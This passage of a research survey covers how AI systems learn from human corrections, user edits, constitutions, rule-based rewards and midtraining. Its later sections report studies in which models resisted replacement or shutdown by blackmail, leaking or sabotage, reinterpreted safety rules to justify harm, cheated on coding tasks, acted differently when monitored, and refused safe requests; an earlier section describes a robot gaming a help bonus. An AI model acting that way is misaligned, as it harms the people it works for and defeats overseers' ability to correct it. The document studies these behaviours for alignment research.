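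The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared how many steps the robot would need to finish after a person's action and after the best action in the same situation. On average, it would need 3.16 times as many steps after a correction, and 1.91 times as many after an action from a full demonstration. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the person moved the robot further from success. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

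These figures depend on the reference model, which may underrate a sound approach that the reference policy seldom tried. People and the trained robot sometimes solved the same task differently, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides. At the end of training, the robot preferred other actions to the ones people had shown it, and the reference model rated the robot's choices at least as highly as theirs. A robot forced to imitate both approaches might mix them.

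### Corrections as hints for exploration

The method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, also called Q-OIL, uses corrections to suggest what the robot should try. The robot receives a small bonus $b$ for each step on which a person was in control. Training then uses two *critics*, models that estimate the total future reward of an action. Their targets are

$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(\text{next}) \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{opt}} \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(\text{next})$$

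where $r$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $b$ is zero when the robot is in control. The robot learns to choose actions that $Q_{\text{opt}}$ scores highly, with a mild additional pull towards imitating the corrections.

The second critic keeps the robot from learning to make mistakes that bring help. If the robot fumbles a cup and a person takes over on the next step, a single critic with a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9 would raise the fumble's estimated value by 0.45, because the fumble led to a bonus. Q-OIL estimates future value with the task critic, which never includes the bonus, so the fumble gains nothing. In simulation, success stayed stable as the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas large bonuses ruined learning when there was only one critic.

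As the robot improves, people step in less often and the bonus has less influence. A poor correction can therefore misdirect the robot for a while, but the task reward eventually outweighs it. This protection works only if the reward measures what people care about. If someone steps in because the robot handles a cup too roughly, but the reward counts only whether the cup arrives, training will mostly discard her judgment too.

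Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. On a real robot arm, with one person supervising three tasks, its success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained two-armed robot, comparing it with a method that combines imitation of corrections with reinforcement learning:

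| Task | Method | Completed the whole task | Share of training under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Imitation and reinforcement | 0% | 25% |
| | Q-OIL | 50% | 18% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Imitation and reinforcement | 30% | 24% |
| | Q-OIL | 70% | 11% |

The backpack result rests on 30 trials per method, but the coffee result rests on only ten, and chance could easily produce seven successes against three. Methods that imitate corrections were competitive when a simulated supervisor gave perfect ones. How closely a system should copy corrections depends on how good they are, and this is also true for edited text.

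### Comparing behaviour before and after a correction

A more cautious reading is that a correction is better than what it replaced, but not necessarily ideal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. For each correction, they ranked each step of the corrected path above the matching step of the path the robot had planned. They also assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person took over, so they ranked each step before the takeover above the next.

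Comparisons with the planned path were better for working out where the person wanted the object to go, while comparisons from the run-up were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the other set. A system that learned from both sets did about as well on each task as the better set alone, including with people whose corrections it had never seen. A method that learns only from the corrected path therefore misses some of the information people provide.

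Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to train a robot. Their assumption that each corrected step is better than the planned one may also be unreliable, because people's actions were better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded. The two studies used different tasks, though, and a person may reasonably prefer a slower path.

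Neither kind of comparison shows why the person preferred the new behaviour. If she drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a nearby cup, take a longer path and change its posture, and she could have wanted any of these changes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting her edit the scene instead. The same robot motion replays while she moves objects, until she finds it acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, its position must be the reason she now accepts the motion.

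In a simulated test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could learn that the laptop was what mattered when given corrections of the robot's actions. When given edits of the scene instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others avoided far too wide an area. Scene edits can also express wishes unrelated to the robot's path, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would move only the object they care about.

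### Three ways to read an edited text

Edits to text raise the same difficulty. Developers can interpret an edit as a target to imitate, a preference for the new version, or a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* gives a theory of when each interpretation works.

The theory supposes that there is an ideal model for the user's needs, and that each edit has at least a probability $\gamma$ of producing the ideal reply. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the robot's discount.) Editing then brings the text closer to the ideal:

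$$D(\text{edited},\ \text{ideal}) \le (1-\gamma)\, D(\text{draft},\ \text{ideal})$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities over replies are. Suppose the drafts are always wrong. If users reach the ideal reply in 90 per cent of their edits, a model that imitates the edits perfectly will be right 90 per cent of the time. If they reach it in 20 per cent, the model will be right 20 per cent of the time, however many edits developers collect. Imitation copies unfinished work faithfully.

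The preference reading can go beyond what users wrote, because it learns the direction of their changes. For this the theory assumes a balance between edits in opposite directions. For any two replies A and B,

$$\frac{\text{chance of editing A into B}}{\text{chance of editing B into A}} = \frac{\text{ideal probability of B}}{\text{ideal probability of A}}$$

We can assume that if users are three times as likely to edit a long reply into a short one as the reverse, the ideal model gives the short reply three times as often as the long one. Under this assumption, edits behave like ordinary preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But if users only ever shorten replies, every comparison favours the shorter text, and the data doesn't show when a reply is short enough.

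Developers can use edits to train a model that predicts how much editing a draft will need, then train the chatbot to write drafts that need little. Theory favours this approach when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the starting model already writes good replies fairly often.

| Reading | What training encourages | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Replies like the edited version | Users who finish the job | Copies whatever they left unfixed |
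| Preference | Moving from draft towards edit | Users who improve the draft only partly | May go too far |
| Cost | Drafts that need little editing | Simple patterns of cost | Ignores what users changed |

The amount of editing is also a crude measure of what a user wanted. A user might change one word to correct a wrong date and twenty in a harmless rephrasing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compares two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence, all written by a language model. By the usual count of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the first haiku was 17 edits from the second and 16 from the sentence. A user who wanted a haiku would have had no reason to replace the first haiku with the second.

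### Which reading won

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* tests the target and preference readings, and two ways of combining them, on summaries and emails. The cost reading was too hard to implement as analysed. A language model simulated the user, with hidden tastes such as "bullet points" or "professional greeting and closing" that varied with the kind of source text. A *strong* user edited each draft to satisfy every taste that applied, while a *weak* user edited for only some of them each time, though both had the same ideal final text.

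The researchers trained a small chatbot on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much a strong user edited its next 200 drafts. The table gives the average number of edits per word of draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
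| Target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both, in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation worked much as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the editing needed when it learned from a strong user but barely reduced it with a weak one. Treating edits as preferences worked better for emails, but it made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the strong user. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before counting edits.

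Combining the two readings in one training run produced by far the best summaries, perhaps because the target limited how far the preferences moved the model. The combination barely helped for emails with a weak user. A different safeguard, shown in the last row, keeps all three trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best option but always came close. Developers who can't tell how thoroughly their users edit may find it more useful than a method that sometimes does much better than the others.

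### What one shortened email could mean

The tests relied on the assumption that every edit expressed a stable preference, but real edits are harder to interpret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email to a colleague to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The 120-word draft opens with a pleasantry, explains the scheduling clash, apologises and suggests three possible times. She deletes 90 words and sends only a request to meet on Thursday at ten.

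Under the target reading, the 30-word email becomes a model answer. Under the preference reading, it beats the draft. Under the cost reading, the draft has a cost of 90 edits in 120 words, or 0.75. None of these records includes her reason, and many general wishes fit the same edit. They matter when she next asks for an email, this time to tell a customer that an order will be late:

| Possible wish | What it implies for the email to the customer |
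|---|---|
| Keep all emails short | A brief message |
| Be brief with close colleagues | Nothing, since the customer is not one |
| Leave out what the reader already knows | Explain the delay, because the customer doesn't know about it |
| Don't apologise | No apology, which the customer would probably resent |
| Offer one option, not several | A single new delivery date |
| Keep the reason for that clash private | Nothing |
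| Get this email sent before a train leaves | Nothing |

One sensible correction can make many later emails worse if it trains the model on the wrong preference. More edits narrow the possibilities, provided they vary. For example, if the user left a long email to another customer unchanged, she probably doesn't want every email to be short. She could also state her preference in a sentence, provided she knew what it was.

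Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, observed this problem with real people. Thirty participants each edited ten summaries to suit either young children or busy managers, while some versions of the system tried to learn from their edits. In one case the system correctly noted that the user had shortened the text significantly, but it had not recorded the lengths, and the next summaries were no shorter. Its notes also contained little about which parts people had removed or why.

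The study also gives reason to be cautious about simulated users. Both learning methods improved after a single edit when a language model took the user's place, but only one improved reliably with people. Gröner and Chiou distrust even that result, because all the participants in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, possibly from fatigue. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (short pieces of text) after people edited them and 157 after the language model did. The sample is small, and the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who completed the study, for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged.

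Those careless participants resemble many real users, and developers who train on logged edits can't easily exclude them. The experimental results in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* come only from simulated edits, so its ranking of methods may not hold for edits by real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the ranking of robot-learning methods changed depending on how they simulated the supervisor.

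### How the draft influences the edit

An edit also depends on the draft it started from. In the largest test of this, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write short paragraphs on political questions. A chatbot then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

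People changed only 23 per cent of the chatbot's paragraphs, and most of those changes were small. More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that a chatbot had written any of them. Even after editing, the chatbot's versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did, on scales from 0 to 100. The distortion was smaller but still present when the chatbot only rewrote the person's own paragraph.

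The writers did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme; on average, they rated this 35 out of 100 for acceptability. Yet they preferred the chatbot's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. In a follow-up study, a warning about the distortion changed neither how often people edited nor which version they preferred.

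The two kinds of judgment conflict unusually directly here. People said that, in general, a chatbot should not exaggerate their views, but they usually left the exaggeration in when they saw it in a particular paragraph. A system that learned from their edits would learn that such exaggeration is usually acceptable. If the amount of editing is used to measure a paragraph's faults, roughly 3,500 of the 4,503 paragraphs would count as perfect because nobody edited them.

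Acting on the general requirement was possible but made the chatbot's versions less popular. Telling the chatbot to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. Röttger and colleagues then trained models on readers' ratings and used them to pick whichever of several drafts was closest to the writer's apparent position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people preferred the chatbot's version in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59. The chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident, qualities people had liked. Participants had little at stake, and someone writing to an employer under their own name might edit more carefully.

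Studies of other kinds of writing have similar findings. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that when authors edited scientific abstracts without knowing who had written them, their edits were about 63 characters smaller for AI-written abstracts than for human-written ones. Much of the difference came from the AI abstracts being easier to read, and authors with doctorates edited them more heavily, so small edits are not always careless. But *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that editing did not remove the overall differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts.

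Editing has the advantage of saving time. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), good AI drafts more than halved the time beginners needed to write audio descriptions for blind viewers. But some beginners missed subtle errors or kept close to the draft's wording.

A user's edit can even reinforce a system's mistake. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with a language model playing a user who wants an article about hot dogs summarised for young children. They supposed that the system had wrongly inferred that the user liked a question-and-answer format, and gave the user a draft in that format. The user made the wording simpler and more playful but kept all four of the draft's questions. When the same simulated user wrote a summary from scratch, it contained no questions and answers. A system that compared the draft with the edit could take the format as approved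 and use it again in the next draft.

One example with a simulated user doesn't show how often this happens. The result from Röttger and colleagues suggests that people, who change so little, may be at least as prone to it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues responded by removing editing from their benchmark, so that the user and the system write separately before the system compares the two texts. Their method also checks each inferred taste against several of the user's texts and drops those that the texts don't support. This breaks the loop, but users have to write full texts, which is the work they wanted the chatbot to do.

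### Editing the inferred preference

A system can also show users what it has inferred and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with choices between options rather than edited text. Their method first asks a language model why someone might choose each option in many pairs. It condenses these reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as privacy and respect for tradition in moral dilemmas, or humour and suspense in films. A preference model then estimates how much each dimension matters to a particular person.

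In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One of three groups only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups saw three statements that the model would infer from it, such as that the person loves emotional films. One of these groups could affirm or remove each statement, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

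The model combines the choices with this feedback by finding the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\ln P(\text{choices} \mid \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term favours weights that explain the person's choices, and the second keeps all the weights small. In the third, $\bar\theta$ contains the weights implied by the person's feedback, and $\mu$ sets how much that feedback counts. If $\mu$ is zero, the model is fitted without the feedback. If it is very large, the weights follow what people say about themselves, regardless of what they chose.

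The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model had not learned from. The first row compares named dimensions with the same number of random ones. The other rows show the effect of adding feedback to a model that already used the named dimensions.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, no feedback | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirming or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (no reliable change) |
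| Changing the strength of statements | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came from the language model's list of what might matter, which kept the preference model from attributing choices to irrelevant differences and required no extra effort from the participants. In the forecasting research that Dawes described, people were good at choosing what a prediction should depend on. Here a language model made that choice, and people improved the result by correcting what the system inferred about them.

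Their corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the choices themselves gave little information. As choices accumulated, models with and without feedback became about equally accurate. Predictions on the dilemmas were best when the feedback had a modest weight, with $\mu$ between 0.01 and 1. The value of 2 that the researchers had used during the live experiment was too high. Similarly, a forecasting algorithm can weight a planner's answer instead of accepting it in full.

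This approach would give the user with the shortened email a short list of statements, such as "prefers brief emails" and "leaves out what the reader already knows", and she could strike out the wrong ones in a few seconds. The experiments are only indirect evidence that this would work, since they involved predicting people's choices, not training a chatbot to write. Participants could also respond only to dimensions on the language model's list, so if the user's real reason were missing, she could not add it.

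People's approval of such statements doesn't prove that they are accurate, either. Participants compared two summaries of their tastes, one that used their feedback and one that did not. All four groups that gave feedback preferred the summary that used it, including the film group whose feedback had not improved the predictions. The preference was stronger for films than for dilemmas. A wrong statement that she approves would affect every later email it applies to, so a system should first check any statement she approves against emails she wrote without a draft.

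## Written rules and constitutions compared with labels and demonstrations

A statement such as "prefers brief emails" affects what a chatbot writes for one user. Developers write similar statements for all users in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. They have to turn the text into examples, labels or scores before a model can learn from it. That step determines how much of the writers' judgment the chatbot learns and how widely a badly worded rule can affect its responses.

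### Turning principles into edits and labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harm with about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. They began with a chatbot that had learned only to be helpful, so it often answered harmful requests.

In the first stage, the chatbot answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a harmful answer. It then criticises its own answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The chatbot first recommends an app, then rewrites its answer to advise against getting into the wifi because doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy. The chatbot criticises and rewrites each answer several times, using a random principle each time, and the researchers train a model to imitate the final versions.

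In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices serve as preference labels for harm. The researchers mix them with human labels for helpfulness, train a reward model on both, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning.

A model, instead of a person, therefore uses the principles to correct the chatbot's outputs, first through edits and then through preference labels. One mistake in the principles can affect many corrections. If one principle in ten is wrong and every answer goes through four rounds of revision, each using one random principle, the wrong principle influences 34 per cent of the rewritten answers. If each label also uses one random principle, the wrong one decides a tenth of the labels.

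Crowdworkers judged the new chatbot less harmful than chatbots trained on human harm labels, at the same level of helpfulness. This saves a lot of labelling, since ordinary training typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. But the two sets of chatbots had learned different standards. The crowdworkers who labelled data for the older chatbots had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which put the older chatbots at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that a few sentences can replace one standard with another using far fewer human labels, but it is weaker evidence that sentences convey the same standard better than labels do.

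Choosing principles at random is also wasteful. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, compare this to a judge applying traffic law to a cybercrime. For each pair of answers, their method picks five rules from a pool of 100, favouring rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. GPT-4 drafted the pool, so the method makes better use of the rules but adds little human knowledge.

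Even ten principles may be more than necessary. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that a single instruction to do what is best for humanity discouraged a wide range of bad behaviour roughly as well as a list of specific principles. The experiment compared two written constitutions, and people only judged the resulting chatbots. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out the drawback that a model interprets such a general principle using its training data. Specific principles gave developers more control over the behaviour they targeted. If one sentence is enough, the model must already contain most of the useful knowledge, with very little supplied by the people who wrote the sentence.

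### Turning rules into a score

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted to specify which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what tone. They used a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

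The policy allowed three kinds of reply. A hard refusal contains a brief apology and states that the chatbot cannot help. A soft refusal, for someone asking about methods of self-harm, also acknowledges the person's distress. For everything else the chatbot should help fully, including with requests that merely mention something dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text. The method turns this policy into a score in four steps:

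1. Researchers break the policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
2. A language model, called the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a given reply.
3. Rules state which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request.
4. A program finds a weight for each proposition, so that the total score ranks replies in the order the rules require.

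The total score adds these weighted probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. (The full version also includes probabilities for whole categories, such as "ideal".) For each pair of replies that the rules put in order, the program tries to reduce the loss

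$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1.5 points and a scolding one 2. The loss is then 1.5. If "criticises the user" receives a weight of −2 and the grader is certain about both replies, the scolding refusal drops to zero points and the loss disappears.

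People state what they want in written rules and an algorithm finds the weights, as with a Lagrange multiplier. But these rules only raise or lower a reply's score, and they don't limit how often the trained chatbot may break the policy.

People labelled very little data for this method. The researchers marked the propositions as true or false for 518 replies and used the results to improve the grader's instructions. A language model wrote all the replies used to fit the weights, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, the four were typically one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply containing the forbidden material.

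### The comparison with human labels

Mu and colleagues also trained a chatbot on human safety labels, using the same prompts and policy. Annotators with months of experience in similar work rated four replies to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7, giving about 27,000 ratings. Members of the research team then judged replies from each chatbot without knowing which one had produced them.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
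|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages $a$ and $b$ as $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either one is low. Rules beat human labels by more than five points. However, the chatbot with no safety training also beat human labels, and it scored only 1.3 points below the rule-based chatbot, a gap that chance could explain. A high F1 score therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot is safe.

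In tests on public prompts, an automatic check found unsafe content in 31 per cent of replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real users when the chatbot had no safety training, 4 per cent when it was trained with rules and 0.2 per cent when it was trained on human labels. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, the chatbot trained on human labels refused 4.5 per cent and the rule-based one 0.5 per cent. The F1 score counts both kinds of failure equally, but developers who consider an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human labels.

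Much of the excessive caution came from a gap in the annotators' instructions. The first chatbot trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the test. The researchers had asked for varied replies but hadn't said how many safe requests should come with a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the safe requests had one, and the data contained three times as many highly rated refusals as poorly rated ones. These safety ratings were just 1 per cent of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make the chatbot refuse safe requests. Every individual rating could have been correct, because the problem was the selection of replies to rate.

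The researchers repaired the data by giving every safe request a bad example, a refusal taken from a list of about 50 they had compiled. They trained the chatbot in the table on the corrected data. A rule against needless refusals avoids the problem because it lowers the score of any such refusal the chatbot produces during training, even if no annotator has seen one like it.

Another mistake came from the annotators' assumptions. When ranking replies to people asking about self-harm, some favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The researchers could correct a rule in one place, whereas they might have to collect the labels again to correct them. But a rule writer who made the same assumption could have sent every user to the US number.

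To compare the methods at equal effort, Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 replies, the same number used for the rules method. A medium-sized chatbot trained on this smaller set scored 81.5 on an automatic version of the F1 test, compared with 85.7 when trained on all the human labels and 94.1 when trained with rules. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of 518 came from different people. The count also leaves out the work of agreeing on a policy, which both methods need, and of repeatedly rewording the grader's instructions.

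Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels also raised the medium-sized chatbot's score from 85.7 to 93.9, mainly because it refused fewer safe requests. The researchers suggest combining rules and labels for essays too. A rule could ban slang, while human labels could show whether an essay is coherent. Rules alone would work poorly there because good writing is hard to break into yes-or-no statements.

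### How well the grader reads the rules

A written rule is only as good as the model that applies it. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the propositions they had labelled by hand:

| Grader | Correct answers | Chance of getting four propositions right |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 4% |
| Small | 68% | 21% |
| Medium | 75% | 31% |
| Large | 94% | 77% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that errors on different propositions are independent. It matters because an ideal reply has to satisfy several propositions at once. With smaller graders, the trained chatbot stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. Small models have improved since 2024, so the sizes are out of date, but developers still need to check a grader against human answers before trusting it. Mu and colleagues warn that using a model instead of people for this work can magnify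 the model's biases.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

The experiments with Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards compared written rules with people's labels for harm. In Anthropic's studies of May 2026, models wrote the training texts on both sides of the comparison. These studies show which texts train a model best, but they don't show whether training on a text works better than using human labels or demonstrations.

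*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to correct an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these demonstrations reduced misconduct in the test scenarios from 22 to 15 per cent, a small gain given how closely the training resembled the test.

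The researchers then had the model write new demonstrations under an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The actions were as good as before, but the transcripts included more explicit reasoning about ethics. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent when they increased the training text from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens.

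In a different set of examples, a user faces a dilemma and asks the chatbot for advice, so the chatbot itself is never tempted to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the closer examples. The model trained on advice also did best on an older, broader test of misconduct.

Training on near-copies of a test can hide a fault without removing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like those in the test.

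### A model's edits, guided by a constitution

To make the advice examples, a model invented a dilemma from one part of Anthropic's constitution and improved the user's question. It was then instructed to follow the constitution while drafting an answer. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit.

| Version of the advice examples | Misconduct after training |
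|---|---|
| All steps | About 1% |
| Without improving the question | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answer | 19% |

The final rewrite is an output correction, since it changes one answer. A model makes the correction using a general text as a guide, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. Almost all the benefit depended on this correction, even though the model that wrote the drafts had already been told to follow the constitution. The results from Kutasov and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that general requirements can replace corrections. They suggest that a general requirement can be most useful as a guide for making thousands of careful corrections.

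The savings are therefore in training text, not in human effort. Nobody measured how long people would have needed to write the constitution and refine the instructions, or how well a few hundred answers by human experts would have worked. The researchers did test a weak form of learned preference by selecting demonstrations with the preference model that Anthropic used in ordinary training, but the results were worse than with the simple filter for good behaviour. They think the preference model's scores were a poor measure of proper conduct in these scenarios.

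### Explaining the examples before showing them

Demonstrations don't specify the reason for a behaviour. One shortened email, for example, could reflect many different wishes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to teach the model the reason beforehand. They add a stage called *midtraining* between pre-training and the usual training on demonstrations, in which the model learns from synthetic documents that discuss how it should behave and why.

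In their simplest experiment, they gave two copies of the small language model Llama 3.1 8B different documents. One set attributed a liking for certain cheeses to their affordability, the other to their association with America. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which a chatbot preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

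The same demonstrations therefore taught two different values, depending on the written explanation. A good explanation can be a powerful way to teach values, which also makes a mistaken one dangerous. A developer who checked only the models' cheese preferences would not have noticed the difference in values.

Li and colleagues then used the method against the kind of misconduct found in Claude. In their tests, a language model working as a company's email assistant learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harming someone or leaking information. The documents explained why fear of replacement can distort judgment, and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were ordinary short conversations.

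| Misconduct rate | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning already produced most of the improvement. When the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, both methods brought Qwen3's misconduct close to zero. The test cannot measure a difference between the methods when both rates are that low, so it is unclear whether the documents would still help in harder situations.

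With less data, training with the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many demonstrations as training without them to reach a similar result, depending on the model and the type of demonstration. This comparison does not count the documents, which contained 41 million tokens. The documents would be worth producing if good demonstrations were hard to get, as when experts write them, but models can now produce both cheaply.

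### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Researchers can use the same method to compare ways of writing a rule. Li and colleagues wrote three documents around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third split them into many detailed rules. The second and third were equally long, so length could not account for a difference between them.

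Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with bare rules. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Policy misuse | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons did better than detailed rules in this experiment, especially with the older model. This may be because a model can find a gap between two detailed rules more easily than it can reconcile a harmful act with a rule's stated purpose. But the experiment covers only five rules about one type of dilemma, and detailed rules could do better where the right answer depends on convention, such as the wording of a legal notice.

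Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for rules helped little in a harder test. They trained three versions of a model, each on a different constitution with the same five rules, including rules to avoid harm and be honest. In one constitution the rules had no stated reason, and in another the only reason was that the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. After reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking rules, all three versions gave harmful answers at similar rates. The researchers also trained two of the versions on exploitable coding tasks, and both learned to cheat.

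The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues gave each rule a substantial explanation, whereas Khursheed and colleagues based harmlessness on America's need for people to trust its AI, which is a weak reason for refusing to help a criminal. Khursheed and colleagues also used a more severe test, which rewarded the model for misbehaving. The results plausibly mean that reasons help a model apply its rules to new situations, but may not protect those rules from later training that rewards breaking them.

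### Whether the lessons last

Several studies have followed models through later training. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes one led by Desiree Cho. Her team added documents based on Anthropic's constitution to the midtraining of a 120-billion-parameter model. They tested the model right after midtraining, after training on conversations, and after training on unrelated school mathematics. At all three points, it blackmailed people about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without the documents.

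Immediately after midtraining, the model was also better at resolving conflicts between values, holding its position when a user pushed back, and behaving the same whether or not it seemed to be monitored, but these advantages disappeared after training on conversations. The order of the documents and the presence of written-out reasoning made little lasting difference. The team did not give a second model the same material later in training, so they could not tell whether introducing it early mattered.

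The effects of other attempts faded more completely. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, but the model's advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that midtraining changed answers to multiple-choice questions about AI misconduct, but the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to realistic conversations and tasks.

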